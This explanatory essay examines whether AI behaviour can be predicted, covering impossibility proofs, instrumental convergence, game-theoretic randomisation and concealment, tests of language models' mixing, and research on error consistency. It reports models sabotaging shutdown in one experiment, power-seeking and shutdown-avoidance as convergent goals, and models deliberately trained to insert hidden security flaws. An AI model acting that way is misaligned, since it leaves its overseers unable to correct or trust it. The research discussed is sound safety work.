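In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offers a proof that people can't precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its ultimate goals. He supposes that a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. She could then make the same decisions herself, which would make her as smart as the system and contradict the definition.

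The argument is weak where it infers that someone who makes the same decisions as an agent must be as smart as the agent. Someone with a copy of Deep Blue can enter the current position and read off the move. She will then play as well as Deep Blue without having learned any chess, but only because Deep Blue is choosing her moves. A commenter on Arbital's entry similarly argues that a person could in principle work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper, but accepts that this would take far too long.

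Arbital's version of the principle excludes both cases because it rules out machine help and allows for limits on what people can work out. Yampolskiy's proof has no such condition. Adding one would fix the proof, but the result would apply only to people working unaided, and AI developers can run copies of their systems.

Running a copy of the system to predict its moves also has limits. If the system samples its outputs, a copy run without the same seed gives only one of the answers the original might give. On a long task, the copy also needs the web pages and messages that the original will receive, and some of those don't exist yet. If the copy can use real tools, running it may be as dangerous as running the original.

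In a familiar situation, a record of what a capable system did before is sometimes enough to predict what it will do. If a deterministic chess program faces the same moves as in yesterday's game, a child with the score sheet can predict all its replies. The score sheet won't help her in a new position, so this example doesn't refute a claim about consistent prediction.

The proof also requires predictions detailed enough to copy. In chess, anyone who can name a move can make it. Elsewhere, people can often predict an action they can't perform, as when an audience member knows that the soprano is about to sing a top C but couldn't sing it himself.

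Yampolskiy's argument supports only the conclusion that an unaided person can't predict every decision of a system that makes better decisions than she does. One unpredictable decision would be enough to make that true. He accepts that people can still make statistical predictions better than chance. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some physical processes are predictable in broad outline even though nobody can work out their details without simulating every step.

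Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. This doesn't follow from the proof, because a guarantee may hold whichever actions the system takes. A bank can't predict how much money its customers will request, but it can guarantee that a machine containing £10,000 won't pay out more. For a very capable agent, such a limit would also have to hold against methods nobody has imagined, which makes a guarantee much harder to give.

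### Is prediction the basic problem?

In an essay for the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that predicting AI systems is a more basic problem than aligning them with human values. They define the prediction problem as finding out in advance whether running a system will lead to an outcome in a target set, such as the outcomes in which humanity survives or those in which the system never lies to its operators. In their view, any solution to alignment requires a solution to prediction, because knowing that a system is aligned means knowing what it will work towards.

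They suspect that the problem can't be solved, because intelligence is closely tied to the ability to predict. If a less intelligent system can easily predict what another system does, the other system is arguably not so intelligent. They fear that this makes the problem paradoxical, because a system would become less predictable as it became more intelligent. This trade-off applies to an agent's moves, but much less clearly to its results. The better the friend drives, the more confidently we can predict that he will reach his destination.

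Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum anticipate this reply. They agree that nobody needs to foresee every move of a Go program, but they object that the reply assumes we know the system's goal. If the goal is just a summary of what the system tends to do, then using it to predict the system's behaviour is circular. If the goal is something the system learned in training, the observer doesn't know what it learned. For example, a robot that has learned to find the red square in a maze might start painting the ground red once it has some paint. Writing a goal directly into the system would solve the problem, but engineers don't know how to do this for the kinds of system most likely to become generally intelligent.

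This is a good criticism of anyone who applies the chess example to trained AI systems without further evidence. But the circularity doesn't make predictions from inferred goals empty, because a goal inferred from behaviour in some situations can predict behaviour in others, as "go right" did for the CoinRun agent. Like any extrapolation, such predictions can fail.

The essay's main argument for pessimism starts from the premise that no intelligent system can be certain of the result of its own deliberation before it has deliberated. If a fairly simple procedure could establish with certainty whether a given system will ever decide to do harm, a sufficiently intelligent system could run that procedure on itself and learn the result of its deliberation in advance. This would contradict the premise, so no such procedure can exist.

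The argument doesn't rule out prediction by an outside predictor whose procedure is more complex than the system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that somebody who knew the state of a person's brain in enough detail could in principle predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner. But they argue that the calculation would take far more work than the choice, so the person couldn't use it as a short cut. They doubt that a predictor of an AI system could be complex enough without being intelligent, and somebody would then have to predict the intelligent predictor too.

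Their larger concession is that people can often predict their own decisions with high confidence, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner. The argument therefore rules out certainty about what deliberation will conclude, but it doesn't rule out probabilistic forecasts. It also doesn't rule out guarantees that hold whatever the system decides. For example, a prisoner may not know what he will want tomorrow but still know that he can't open his cell door.

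Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that, with so much at stake, a probabilistic forecast would need a proven margin of error. That demand is reasonable, and they argue that nobody has a reliable way to meet it. They also appeal to the good regulator theorem, according to which anything that successfully controls a system must contain a model of it. They infer that a controller for an advanced AI system would have to be about as complex as the system, and potentially as dangerous. This is less convincing, because a controller needs to represent only what affects the outcome it controls. A thermostat controls a room's temperature without representing the furniture or the guests. The theorem doesn't resolve whether harm from an AI system depends on similarly few variables, which is an open question.

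The essay also explains why a better-known impossibility result proves less than it seems to. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) argued that no single procedure can decide whether every possible AI system is safe. Someone could write a system that harms people only if some other program eventually stops running, and computer scientists have proved that no method can tell for every program whether it will stop. But a developer has to predict only the system she builds. People make reliable calculators even though no general method can decide whether any given program will always work as one.

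### Different goals, similar means

An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal may still be able to predict some of the steps it will take. The passenger in the car has the opposite problem, knowing the destination but not the turns. Instrumental convergence is the idea that many different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources, gathering information and avoiding being switched off. Money, for example, is useful for both opening a bakery and sailing around the world. In a thought experiment from Arbital, which Yampolskiy quotes, we find an enormous alien machine. If it harvested energy efficiently and carried it through superconducting cables, we could infer that somebody had designed it to do something, even if we didn't know what the energy was for.

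Suppose an agent can stop now and get outcome A, or carry on and choose later between B, C and D, with no penalty for the delay. If each of the four is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, there is a 75% chance that it will carry on. With 99 later outcomes instead of three, the chance is 99%. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal can therefore predict that it will probably keep its options open.

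The calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. Developers don't pick goals at random, and if training makes A the agent's favourite outcome in 90% of cases, the agent will carry on in only 10%, however many other outcomes there are. Gaining resources also takes time and effort. More money would help the friend reach the airport in almost any emergency, but he won't stop on the way to start a business, because the flight leaves soon and he already has enough petrol. Instrumental convergence is most plausible for agents with ambitious, long-term goals and easy ways of gaining resources.

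Yampolskiy makes the much stronger claim that such instrumental goals are universal among sufficiently intelligent agents, and that they all reduce to a single drive to become the most intelligent agent possible. An agent whose only goal is to switch itself off within the next minute is a counterexample, because it has little use for more intelligence.

A more basic objection is that advanced AI may not consist of agents with long-term goals. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* reviews Eric Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services, in which superintelligence consists of many narrow systems that each perform a particular task. An observer would have little reason to expect a translation service with no aim beyond the current document to seek resources. The paper also considers pressures that could lead developers to build power-seeking agents anyway, so Drexler's model describes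 only one possible future, and the prediction could still hold in others.

Even where the idea applies, its predictions are coarse. An observer might predict that an agent will probably try to obtain more computing power, but not when or how, or what it will do with that power. Inferring an agent's plan from the resources it collects is also risky. In Langosco and colleagues' game with keys and chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. An observer who concluded that it was gathering resources for some larger purpose would have been wrong, because training had simply taught it to collect keys.

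## When is an agent unpredictable on purpose?

Garry Kasparov would probably still beat a weaker chess player who knew his next move. But a footballer taking a penalty is much less likely to score if the goalkeeper knows which way the ball will go, so he has a reason to be hard to predict. Game theory explains when an agent gains from being unpredictable and how often it should choose each move.

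### How stakes set the odds

In an invented game, a row player and a column player each choose left or right at the same moment. If both choose left, the row player takes 3 points from the column player. If both choose right, the row player takes 1 point. Otherwise, neither player wins anything. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses.

If the column player can predict her move, he always picks the other side and she wins nothing. Suppose instead that she chooses left with probability p. She then wins 3p on average if he chooses left and 1 − p if he chooses right. If he knows p, he will pick whichever side costs him less, so she does best when the two are equal:

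3p = 1 − p, which gives p = 1/4.

| Her chance of choosing left | Average win if he chooses left | Average win if he chooses right | Average win if he knows her odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A policy that picks between moves with set probabilities is a mixed strategy. By the same calculation, the column player should also choose left a quarter of the time. When both players use these probabilities, neither can gain by changing alone, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The row player then averages 3/4 of a point per round.

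If the prize for left rises from 3 to 9, the equation becomes 9p = 1 − p, so p falls to 1/10 and the game is worth 9/10. She chooses left less often even though its prize is larger, because the column player now has more to lose on left and mostly chooses right. If she kept choosing left a quarter of the time, he could always choose right and limit her to an average of 3/4.

Like a good rock-paper-scissors program, an agent that mixes strategically therefore adjusts its frequencies to the stakes. There is no reason to expect the random draw of tokens to do this. To show strategy, the frequencies must also change in the right direction, because a naive player attracted by the 9 points would change hers too, by choosing left more often.

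A mixed strategy makes only the next move unpredictable. The row player loses nothing by announcing that she chooses left a quarter of the time, and anyone can then predict that she will choose left about 250 times in 1,000 rounds. If both players use their equilibrium strategies in the original game, she has about a 95% chance of winning between 700 and 800 points in total over those rounds.

### Hiding a fixed plan

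She could also write out her moves for the next hundred rounds in advance, playing left in a quarter of them, in no recognisable order. The list protects her as well as dice would, as long as the column player never sees it. If he does, she wins nothing, whereas a player who draws each move afresh can safely let him know her odds.

An agent that chooses its action at random still needs some secrecy. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) points out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that the opponent must not see the result of the draw or any preparations that reveal it. An AI agent must therefore hide the seed of its random number generator.

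In a one-off encounter, an agent can be unpredictable to others without randomizing, as long as it hides its decision. For example, an agent in a sealed auction can calculate its bid by a fixed rule that it keeps secret. If a tester runs the agent ten times and sees ten identical bids, the agent probably isn't randomizing, but its bid may still surprise the other bidders. Because the rule is fixed, though, a rival with a copy of the agent can run the copy and learn the bid.

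### When an agent wants others to know the risk

Schelling argues that randomness has a different role when the players also share some interests. An agent in that situation often wants others to predict its behaviour correctly. For example, a country fighting a limited war may want its enemy to understand which limits it will respect, even if it sends out aircraft at random times within those limits.

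His best-known use of randomness is the threat that leaves something to chance. Someone in a rowing boat tells his companion to row or he will drown them both, and she doesn't believe him. If he starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, she has more reason to row. He no longer has to persuade her that he would choose to drown, because whether the boat tips is now partly a matter of chance.

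A simple calculation based on Schelling's shows why a moderate risk can be better than a certain disaster. The numbers are invented. Rowing is worth 0 to the companion, refusing is worth 1 if the boat stays upright, and capsizing costs her 4. If refusing brings a probability r of capsizing, she should row when

(1 − r) − 4r < 0, so when r > 1/5.

The man gains 1 if his companion rows, gets 0 if she refuses and nothing happens, and loses 20 if they capsize. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she won't row whatever he does, perhaps because she has hurt her arm. If he threatens a risk r of capsizing when she refuses, and this is enough to persuade her whenever she can row, his expected result is 0.9 − 0.1 × 20r = 0.9 − 2r. A threat of certain capsizing gives him −1.1, which is worse than making no threat. A 25% risk is still enough to persuade her if she can row, and it gives him 0.4.

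In a mixed strategy, the agent draws at random to stop its opponent from reacting to the move. In Schelling's threat, the agent wants the opponent to react, so it makes the odds as clear as possible. Schelling imagines a box with a roulette wheel that might start a war on any given day. The other side knows the odds, and nobody can stop the wheel until that side complies. A 1% risk each week adds up to a risk of about 41% over a year. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) modelled the Cuban missile crisis as a contest of this sort, and their results suggest that it came very close to disaster.

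An agent using deliberate ambiguity conceals what it wants or what would make it act. A collector at a flea market may look at six clocks so that the seller can't tell which one she came for and raise its price. She deliberately creates goal uncertainty for the seller, and she doesn't need randomness to do it.

Schelling thinks ambiguity usually weakens a threat. Someone who says he *may* act admits that he hasn't committed himself, and if he then does nothing, he confirms the suspicion that he never would. But openness can help an enemy, as when a country stations troops in a disputed area to prove it would fight and so reveals where they are. Ambiguity is therefore useful to an agent when others would use knowledge of its aims against it, but harmful when the agent needs to be believed.

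### Footballers and poker programs

Penalty kicks are a good test of the theory because the ball reaches the goal in about 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper has to choose a side at the same time as the kicker. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, collected data on 1,417 penalty kicks from professional matches, mostly in Spain, Italy and England. Kickers scored 93% to 95% of the time when the goalkeeper went the other way. When the goalkeeper guessed correctly, kickers scored 70% of the time on their stronger side and 58% on their weaker side. One can calculate from these rates how often each player should choose each side.

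| | Equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker chooses his weaker side | 38.5% | 40.0% |
| Goalkeeper chooses that side | 42.0% | 42.3% |

The same rates imply that kickers should score 79.6% of the time overall, and they actually scored 80.1%.

Averages can hide players who are individually predictable, so Palacios-Huerta also examined the 42 players with at least 30 penalties each. A player who mixes correctly should be equally successful on both sides. Three players' success rates differed between sides at the 5% significance level, when chance alone would produce about two such cases. With so few kicks per player, however, the test misses large differences. One kicker who scored 93% on one side and 69% on the other still passed. More strikingly, these players' choices did not depend on their previous ones, whereas people who try to act randomly usually switch too often.

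The skill seems to come from practice. In Palacios-Huerta and Volij's *Experientia Docet* (2008), professional footballers playing a laboratory game with the same structure stayed close to the equilibrium, while college students did not.

Poker programs learn to be unpredictable by playing against themselves. Brown and Sandholm (2019) built Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em that began by playing at random. After each simulated hand, it calculated how much better or worse each alternative action would have done and added the difference to that action's running total. It then gave actions with higher totals a higher probability. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy from this method approaches a Nash equilibrium. That guarantee doesn't extend to six players, but Pluribus still came out ahead over 10,000 hands against 13 professionals, five at a time, according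 to Carnegie Mellon University, where it was partly developed.

The resulting strategy includes bluffing. Brown explained in Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* that opponents would learn to fold if the program bet only on good hands. Darren Elias, a professional who lost to Pluribus, told the university that its major strength is its mixed strategies and that most people can't randomise so consistently (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine). Pluribus does not adapt to its opponents' habits, so anyone with a copy could in principle work out the probability of each move in a given situation, but they still would not know which move would come next.

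### Can language models randomise?

Language models are bad at choosing at random with a stated probability, even though they already draw tokens at random. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, making 100 separate requests at each probability. When asked for "1" 49% of the time, the models answered "0" almost every time. Setting Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to its maximum made essentially no difference. In a matching game, models worked out the right odds but failed to follow them.

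The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant may partly explain why assistants are poor at randomness. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reports that models without this training are better at randomness. Its tests included rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against an opponent that could query the model to predict its moves.

A model might fail because it doesn't identify the need to randomise, or because it can't randomise. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) separates these problems with a game based on an old Chinese story about horse racing. In the game, the system can make the random choice for the model. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tests for both problems in six recent models.

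In Foster's main game, the row player wants to match the column player's choice and the column player wants to avoid a match. Foster raised the row player's prize for one of the two matches from 2 times a base amount to 4 times and then 8 times, without changing the column player's prizes. In equilibrium, the row player still chooses each option half the time, because the row player's probabilities depend only on the column player's prizes. The column player should choose the option with the larger prize less often. The prompt described the prizes but did not include an instruction to randomise.

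When the models reasoned before answering and the large prize was at its highest, all six chose the side with that prize in at least 95% of their replies as row player. People had done so 96% of the time in an earlier experiment. With equal prizes, the models' average was close to one half, but only because Foster had varied the order of the options. Gemma 4 chose whichever option came first in all 1,440 replies, which would look like perfect mixing to someone who saw only the average.

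Many of the replies contained the right odds. In a sample of 48 from three models, every reply calculated the equilibrium and then gave a reason for choosing a single action. In a one-off game against an opponent who is already mixing correctly, a player loses nothing by doing this, because every action in the equilibrium mix earns the same on average. But a popular model makes the same choice against thousands of people, and those who learn its habits can profit from them.

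Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number. The table shows how often they used it at the two higher prizes, and how far their choices were from equilibrium on average.

| Model | Used the tool | Average error, percentage points | Could an informed opponent profit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Nearly always | 2.2 | No detectable gain |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 4.8 | No detectable gain |
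| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 5.4 | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 62% | 8.5 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% (highest prize only) | 12.0 | Yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7% | 19.1 | Yes |

Against the last four models, an opponent who had studied their choices could earn about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium. Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of its decisions when the prizes were equal, which suggests that it used the random number to break ties rather than to avoid being predicted.

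Without the tool, the six models missed the probabilities Foster asked for by 15 to 19 percentage points on average, compared with 1 to 3 points with it, which is about what chance would produce. Showing the models their previous choices instead of giving them the tool made their choices too regular. When told to choose each option half the time, Gemma 4 chose each exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences, whereas truly random choices would split evenly in only about 12.

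There is very little evidence that language models randomise strategically without prompting. Haiku and Luna come closest to doing so. Nobody told them to randomise, but the prompt offered them a random-number tool, and they were playing a simple game with two choices. Their behaviour there is weak evidence of what an agent would do when negotiating a contract. For now, sampling is a much better explanation than strategy when a chatbot gives different answers to the same question. This could change, because an agent with a command line can easily generate random numbers, and training against opponents who exploit its habits might teach it to use them.

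### Removing the reason to hide

Watching an agent that randomizes its moves reveals only the probability of each move, so a better remedy is to change the payoffs so that the agent loses nothing by being predicted. Suppose the column player in the first game wins the same number of points as the row player instead of losing that number. The row player can now announce that she will choose left, the column player will also choose left, and each will get 3 points. She averaged only 0.75 points when she had to hide her move.

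Similarly, a company's purchasing agent has a reason to conceal its budget if sellers can raise their prices to match, but not if it buys at published prices. Some conflicts can't be removed this way. Football, for example, requires a kicker and a goalkeeper to want opposite results.

An agent can also make itself predictable by giving up its other options, as when an army burns the bridges behind it to show that it won't retreat. In a zero-sum game, committing to one move can hurt the agent, but committing to well-chosen odds does not. The other side can make a commitment too. If a seller must set his price before learning the buyer's budget, the buyer no longer loses by revealing that budget.

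An agent can disclose some information and keep the rest secret. Schelling suggests that countries could monitor an arms agreement by inspecting random samples. The samples would show whether each side was complying without revealing enough to help plan a surprise attack. Tax inspectors could likewise publish the share of returns they audit but keep secret which returns they have chosen until the audits begin.

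For AI agents, Foster recommends specifying the correct odds when they are known, supplying a random-number tool, and checking how often the agent makes each choice. An operator who also controls the tool's seed can work out each draw in advance, while opponents still can't. This works only if the agent uses the tool, which Gemma 4 rarely did at the higher prizes, so the operator should also check the tool's log.

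## Do repeated runs show whether errors are random or systematic?

If an AI system gets a question wrong, running it again several times shows whether it repeats the mistake. A mistake that appears in only some runs may come from random token sampling, but chance doesn't explain one that recurs in every run. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a measure and applied it to several language models, as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They wanted to know whether very capable systems will fail by steadily pursuing goals that nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

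### Splitting an error in two

The measure starts from a standard formula in statistics:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the average of a system's answers is from the right answer, and variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around their own average. The law of total variance splits a forecaster's uncertainty, whereas this formula splits a system's errors, so it only works if there is a right answer to measure from. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

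Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

It is 0 if the system makes exactly the same mistakes in every run, and close to 1 if its answers are right on average but scatter widely.

We can write the answer to a multiple-choice question as a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The error, called the Brier score, is the sum of the squared differences between this list and the list for the correct answer. It is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. Suppose two models repeatedly take a quiz of ten questions with four options each. The steady model gets the same eight questions right in every run and always gives the same wrong answers to the other two. The wavering model answers each question correctly in 80% of runs and otherwise picks each of the three wrong options equally often.

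| | Steady model | Wavering model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80% | 80% |
| Average error | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Squared bias | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.35 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.87 |

The two models have the same accuracy, but asking again helps only with the second.

Under this formula, rare errors count as incoherent more or less automatically, even when the model always makes the same mistake. If a model picks the right option with probability p and one particular wrong option the rest of the time, the squared bias is 2(1 − p)² and the error is 2(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is p. A model that answers correctly in 99% of runs and gives the same harmful answer in the other 1% therefore scores 0.99.

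The same thing happens with code. Hägele and colleagues scored coding tasks by the automated tests that each solution passes. If an agent passes a certain test in a fraction m of its runs, then

error = 1 − m, squared bias = (1 − m)², variance = m(1 − m),

and the error-incoherence on that test is m, the pass rate. For a whole set of tests, counted equally, there is a simple way to read the score. Pick one of the agent's failures at random and run the agent again on that task: the error-incoherence is the chance that it passes the test this time.

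For the multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mostly used a version of the bias-variance split based on logarithms of probabilities, and the Brier version gave similar trends. They also asked the leading commercial models to give a probability for each option instead of choosing one, which affects what counts as variance. A model that assigns 50% to A and 50% to B in every run has bias but no variance, while a model that picks A in half its runs and B in the other half has both.

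### What they ran

The models, all current in summer 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. They answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (57 subjects), and worked on SWE-bench Verified. They also answered safety questions, such as ones about being disconnected, for which the question set marks one answer as desirable. In an example that Hägele and colleagues chose for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt.

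Each question or task had at least 30 runs. In a check with 100 answers per question from o3-mini, the averages over the whole set stabilized at around 30 answers per question, but the figures for single questions did not necessarily stabilize by then.

For the 30 runs on GPQA and MMLU, Hägele and colleagues used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and drew three answers with each. Some of the variance on these questions therefore comes from changing the input, which is not sampling randomness in the sense used here. On the safety questions, they repeated the same question, so the variance there is a cleaner measure of sampling randomness.

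### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues found that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for every task and model they tested, and they call it their most robust finding.

The finding doesn't simply follow from long tasks usually being hard and hard tasks producing more mistakes, because more mistakes don't raise the score by themselves. On a single coding test, the score equals the pass rate, so failing more often lowers it. The score can rise on hard tasks only if a larger share of the failures are ones that another run might avoid.

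Hägele and colleagues also split each model's answers to the same GPQA question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer half was nearly as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors were much less consistent. They found a similar pattern on SWE-bench when they compared runs with many actions to runs with few.

This rules out the simplest explanation, that hard questions cause both long reasoning and scattered errors. It is still possible that, on many questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long argument can be found for any of them. Long answers would then scatter more no matter who was answering, and the result would reflect a property of the questions rather than of the models.

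The best evidence on this point comes from the settings that let users choose how much a model reasons. Raising this reasoning budget made the models more accurate and slightly reduced error-incoherence for all of them except Sonnet 4. So errors became less consistent when a model happened to reason for longer, but in most cases not when its budget was larger. This suggests that unusually long reasoning is at least partly a symptom of inconsistency rather than a cause, in the way that a student who fills three pages on a short question is probably unsure of the answer. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the companies don't publish how the budgets work and a larger budget may change more than the length. Hägele and colleagues suspect that it also helps models to backtrack and correct themselves.

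The correlation is useful to someone using an agent even if its cause is unknown. A run that lasts much longer than usual is a good candidate for a second attempt.

### Do larger models make more consistent errors?

The results for model size are much less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model they tested reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On questions that needed little reasoning, their remaining errors were also more consistent. In the group with the longest reasoning, bias fell with size about as fast as in the other groups, but variance fell more slowly, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

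On MMLU, error-incoherence in the hardest group also tended to rise with size for Google's Gemma 3 models, but not for Meta's Llama 3. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM pointed out that Gemma 3's errors became more consistent with size in four of the five groups and only slightly less consistent in the fifth. He thinks Qwen3's rising slopes look like noise.

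Hägele and colleagues also trained their own small models on an artificial task. They wrote an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. They then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to imitate its steps. The models had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters. Each model started from 4,096 different points and took 2,048 steps from each. Bias measures how far the average end point is from the bottom of the bowl, and variance measures how widely the end points are spread. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

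Because the models used greedy decoding, the variance in this experiment comes entirely from the different starting points, not from sampling. It is a reasonable measure of how consistently a model reaches a target from various situations, but not of how much 30 answers to one question vary.

Their third line of evidence is an older survey by one of the team. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the "hot mess theory", that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and tested it by asking 14 researchers he knew for their opinions. Some of them listed 60 machine-learning models, living things, well-known people and organisations. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by how well each entity's behaviour fits a single set of goals. In every category, the entities that the first group thought smarter were ones that the second group thought less coherent.

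Sohl-Dickstein presents this as a pilot study and acknowledges its weaknesses. The raters agreed well on intelligence but disagreed widely on coherence, so they may have understood the coherence question in different ways. People may also mistake behaviour they don't understand for incoherence. For example, a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but do more things that people don't understand.

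Readers in the LessWrong discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* also argued that a simple device looks coherent partly because we only see it where it works. They said the list of organisations has a selection problem too. If an organisation can become well known by being either clever or single-minded, a list of well-known ones will contain few that are neither, so the two qualities will seem opposed even if they are unrelated in general.

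RobertM complains that the paper's abstract emphasises the cases where larger models were less consistent, although in most experiments consistency stayed the same or improved with size. One of the paper's authors replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, since the survey and the artificial task both show a clear rise in inconsistency and only the language model results are mixed. That is true, but the survey and the artificial task tell us the least about large language models. The evidence supports the claim that making a model larger doesn't reliably make its errors more consistent, but not a general rule that larger models are less consistent.

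Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the raw data of Hägele and colleagues in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* and found the opposite trend on most conventional measures of consistency, which makes the modest reading more attractive. Both results can be correct because error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model has a squared bias of 0.40 and a variance of 0.20, and a large one has 0.10 of each. The large model has half the variance but an error-incoherence of 50%, compared with 33% for the small one. A company that wants to know how much its chatbot's answers will differ between customers should look at the variance itself.

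### What averaging removes

If variance is the problem, the obvious remedy is to run the system several times and combine the answers. For the average of E independent answers,

Variance of the average = Variance / E,

while the bias stays the same. Averaging ten answers from the wavering model in the quiz would cut its variance from 0.35 to 0.035 and leave its squared bias at 0.05. Its total error would fall from 0.40 to about 0.09, and its error-incoherence from 0.87 to 0.39. The steady model would gain nothing.

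Hägele and colleagues tested this by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and comparing averages of up to 32 answers. The variance of these averages was inversely proportional to the number of answers in each, as the formula predicts.

People usually need one answer rather than an average, so they take the most common one across runs. This works well if the right answer is the most common, but otherwise it makes things worse. If a model gives a particular wrong answer in 60% of runs and the right answer in 40%, a majority vote over 101 runs will be wrong about 98% of the time. Voting also can't remove an error caused by the prompt's wording if every run uses that wording.

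Hägele and colleagues note that combining an agent's attempts is often impractical when its actions are irreversible. A bookkeeper can ask for ten drafts of a letter and compare them, but if her assistant has already paid the wrong supplier, learning that it would have paid the right one in nine other runs doesn't recover the money. Combining attempts is still possible if the operator can first try the task in copies of the system's environment.

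### The trouble with the word "incoherent"

*The Hot Mess of AI* originally called its measure "incoherence", and its abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, still used that word in April 2026. In ordinary English, people are incoherent if they contradict themselves or pursue aims that defeat each other. RobertM argues that the paper conflates this meaning with the technical one. Under the technical meaning, an almost perfect model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is extremely incoherent, because nearly all of its error is variance, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent.

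A commenter on his post compared the mistake to one described in the 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. In that mistake, researchers invent a quantity, name it after a human trait, study the quantity, and then announce discoveries about the trait.

The criticism of the name is right, and the authors largely accepted it. One wrote in the discussion that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise term. The same author also listed two other possible meanings of coherence that the paper did not study: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single run are consistent with each other. The second could matter a great deal for agents, because an agent might pursue a different mistaken plan in every run yet follow each plan consistently to the end. Error-incoherence would count all of those errors as variance.

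The authors then renamed the measure "error-incoherence" and revised the paper's blog post. One of them admitted that they had written the post much more hastily than the paper, and apologised. The original post, which RobertM quotes at length, claimed that "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence". The new version claims only that scale doesn't imply more coherent errors. It also describes the results as "a piece of evidence" about future failures, rather than simply as evidence, and adds that the method needs well-defined targets such as test answers. The post still suggests that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for, but measuring variance isn't enough to support that conclusion.

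### Do newer models contradict themselves?

Graham and colleagues set out to measure something closer to the everyday meaning of incoherence. They argue that a perfectly coherent model can give varying answers if the question is ambiguous or the model has no preference. They cite an experiment in which researchers asked models to work through a series of problems and also to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation, but this largely stopped once the prompt made clear which instruction took priority. In another experiment, models had to choose between options and appeared to have unstable preferences. When a later study added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

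To exclude both causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions where the stakes are high or the right response is obvious. One asks whether it's fine to drive home after four beers. They put each question to a model 20 times, and another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If a fraction pₖ of the answers takes position k, the spread is

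H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ,

and exp(H) is the effective number of positions. An even split between two positions gives 2, and a split of 19 to 1 gives about 1.2.

The 16 ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, averaged only 1.06 positions. Each took a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions.

The models that contradicted themselves had been deliberately trained to misbehave. Safety researchers often train a model on one narrow bad habit and study it as a stand-in for a misaligned AI. One such model, trained to write code with hidden security flaws, averaged about 2.4 positions. When Graham and colleagues asked it 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities. Another is known for taking on the persona of Hitler when asked who it is. It was equally likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?", so it seems to bring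 him up in many contexts rather than play him consistently.

This is probably the best use of repeated runs as evidence about goals. Researchers usually report how often a model of this kind gives misaligned answers, but a rate of 40% could come from a model that holds a bad goal steadily and shows it only sometimes, or from one that switches between personas. Contradictions among 20 answers read side by side can count against the first explanation. But two of the least consistent models had also become noticeably worse at school mathematics, so their contradictions may partly reflect general damage from the training.

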